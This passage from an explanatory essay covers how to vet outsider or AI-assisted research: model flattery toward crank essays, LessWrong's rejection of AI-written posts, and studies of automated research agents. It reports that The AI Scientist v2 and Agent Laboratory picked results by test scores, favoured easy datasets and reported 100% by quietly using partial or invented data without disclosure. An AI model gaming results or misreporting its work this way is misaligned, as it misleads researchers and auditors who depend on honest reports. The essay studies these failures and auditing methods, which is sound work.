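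Another commenter tried the first step on their own self-described crank-flavoured essay, which claimed that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it, GPT-5 was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the commenter's own opinion. Eggsyntax had seen similar flattery from Gemini and planned to stop recommending that model. These models are now out of date, and newer ones may be better critics, but a single favourable answer from any model is still much weaker evidence than a successful experiment.

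The guide states that using a language model does not make an idea wrong. Its checks, especially preregistration, would also help professional researchers.

### What LessWrong turns away

LessWrong, the forum where the toroidal monitor appeared, reviews every new user's first submission. By May 2023 its moderators had begun to publish the submissions they reject, usually with a reason. They explain in *[New] Rejected Content Section* that letting readers vote on everything exposed many people to poor posts, while rejecting posts privately would have kept others from catching the moderators' mistakes. Their standard reasons include that the reasoning is muddled, that the post ignores earlier discussion, and that the introduction doesn't make the main point clear. Authors can appeal by message or argue their case in public.

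By 2025, AI use had become the most visible reason for rejecting posts. A copy of LessWrong's *Moderation Log* from around the middle of that year shows ten rejected posts. Moderators rejected seven under a rule against work that was generated, co-written or heavily assisted by a language model, or that otherwise relied on one. They rejected an eighth because it was not clearly free of such text, and the other two because they were difficult to evaluate. Ten posts are too few to estimate an overall rate. Several match the guide's warning signs. One proposes that time has three dimensions, another that consciousness resolves the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, and a third describes a "Symbolic Cognitive System" that grew out of recursive conversations with a model.

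Applying this rule is much quicker than checking the mathematics, but it relies on how a post was written, which is at best a rough guide to whether its claims are true. A careful experiment can have a machine-written description, and people have long produced unsupported theories without a machine's help.

### Automated research systems

Luo and colleagues showed that Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 choose what to report partly by test scores. They ranked five versions of a project by their training and validation results, and the test results originally followed the same order. They then reversed the test results, so that the version with the worst training and validation results had the best test score, and asked each system to choose again.

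| Version chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

After the swap, the AI Scientist v2 picked the worst version almost half the time. A system that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices as before.

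The systems also did other things that could produce spurious wins. Luo and colleagues had The AI Scientist v2 choose from 20 datasets. It made 47% of its choices from the easiest group when they showed it the best previous score on each dataset, compared with 18% when they withheld the scores. In another test, they corrupted 20% or 30% of the labels so that a valid method could score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It hadn't trained on the test data, but in these and two other runs it had used part of the data or invented an easier dataset, and the final papers did not always disclose this.

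Such problems are hard to detect even with logs and code, which raised the accuracy of an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 51% to 74%. With them, the auditor still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Half of the projects in the test were flawed. If only one in ten were, about 78% of the auditor's alarms would be false at the same error rates. Luo and colleagues planted some of the flaws by hand, and these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A newer model might do better, and the test did not directly measure how well human reviewers detect flaws.

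Studies from 2026 suggest that the basic problem remains. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that typical systems keep no record of the comparisons they discard, and that the precautions they most often omit include preregistration and disclosure of every test they tried. This matters more as experiments become easier to run. An agent that tried 1,000 independent meaningless scores on five survival-seekers and five reward-seekers would find about eight that separated the two groups perfectly.

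*ProbeAudit* (2026) examines how automated systems choose experiments and warns that grading only the final output hides unreliable decisions along the way. In one example, a model improves after a researcher rescales its inputs. Several mechanisms could explain the improvement, so the automated system has to choose a new experiment that would distinguish between them.

Better records help auditors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system that saves its work at regular checkpoints so that other AI agents can audit it. These agents helped scientists prevent leakage from a test set and detect forbidden downloads. They were less accurate on the records of two other systems. In one of those cases, all three auditors failed to notice that a report had omitted a warning about another form of threshold leakage, in which the same validation data was used both to choose the model and to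 evaluate it.

*CrossAudit* (2026) proposes audits by models from different companies, because language models tend to favour text they wrote themselves and models trained on similar data may share blind spots. The LessWrong guide advises consulting a fresh model for similar reasons, although a fresh copy of the same model would have the same blind spots.

Automated systems can also inherit the bias of the published record. *Dead Science Walking*, a 2026 position paper, warns that a system that learns from a literature with few null results could test thousands of hypotheses before anyone corrects its assumptions. The paper does not claim that every failure it describes has already happened. If the literature on borrowed formalisms consists mostly of successes, it gives an AI system little evidence that the next attempt to use one will fail.

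### Sound ideas that a filter rejects

Lipton and Steinhardt concede that strict standards might keep some original ideas from being published, since such ideas are more likely to be unusual and speculative. A breakthrough paper in image recognition proposed several techniques without ablations, and later research found that some of them were unnecessary. But the experiments were expensive and the results so significant that waiting for ablations might have done the field more harm than good. Lipton and Steinhardt would rather researchers share an idea that can't meet their standards than withhold it.

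This exception applies less strongly to a gridworld detector, whose ablations take minutes, but its inventor may still have trouble getting anyone to look at it. One commenter on the LessWrong guide argued that many breakthroughs look unpromising to experts at first, and recalled that physicists initially dismissed Richard Feynman's diagrams. Another commenter had heard researchers at scientific conferences discuss whether ageing protects against cancer, an idea similar to the one in the essay on ageing.

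A rule against AI-assisted writing particularly disadvantages people who are not fluent in English or have no colleagues to edit their work. One writer whose post appears in LessWrong's log said that ChatGPT had helped only with editing and summarizing, and that all the arguments were their own. The moderators rejected the post under the AI rule. It may have had other faults, but the writer could reasonably feel that nobody had assessed the argument.

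The case for filtering is that experts have limited time. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 submissions from outsiders contain a sound idea and that each submission takes an hour to assess. Without a filter, experts spend 100 hours for each sound idea they find. A filter that passes 80% of the sound submissions and 10% of the others reduces this to about 13 hours, but rejects two of the ten sound submissions. If nobody is willing to spend 1,000 hours, the alternative may be that experts read none of the submissions and miss all ten sound ideas. LessWrong's moderators tell new users that filtering means they risk only a short explanation from a moderator instead of downvotes from many readers.

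Credentials would be a poor substitute for these filters. Fredrickson was an established psychologist and the positivity ratio appeared in *American Psychologist*, one of the field's best-known journals, but it was a graduate student who started the successful challenge.

Outsiders can improve their chances by checking their own results. The commenter who objected most carefully to the guide's second step also thought that many scoffers would take an unpopular theory seriously if its author had made a precise prediction and tested it. Doing so takes unusually little work for a detector on a toy task. The inventor can publish the code, freeze the settings, preregister a comparison with a simple classifier on the raw features, and test both on agents that somebody else wrote. A reviewer can then understand the result without knowing anything about density matrices.

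LessWrong's public log could also help measure how many sound ideas its filter rejects. Someone could mix a random sample of rejected posts with accepted ones, rewrite them all in the same style, and ask experts to judge the claims without knowing which posts had been rejected.
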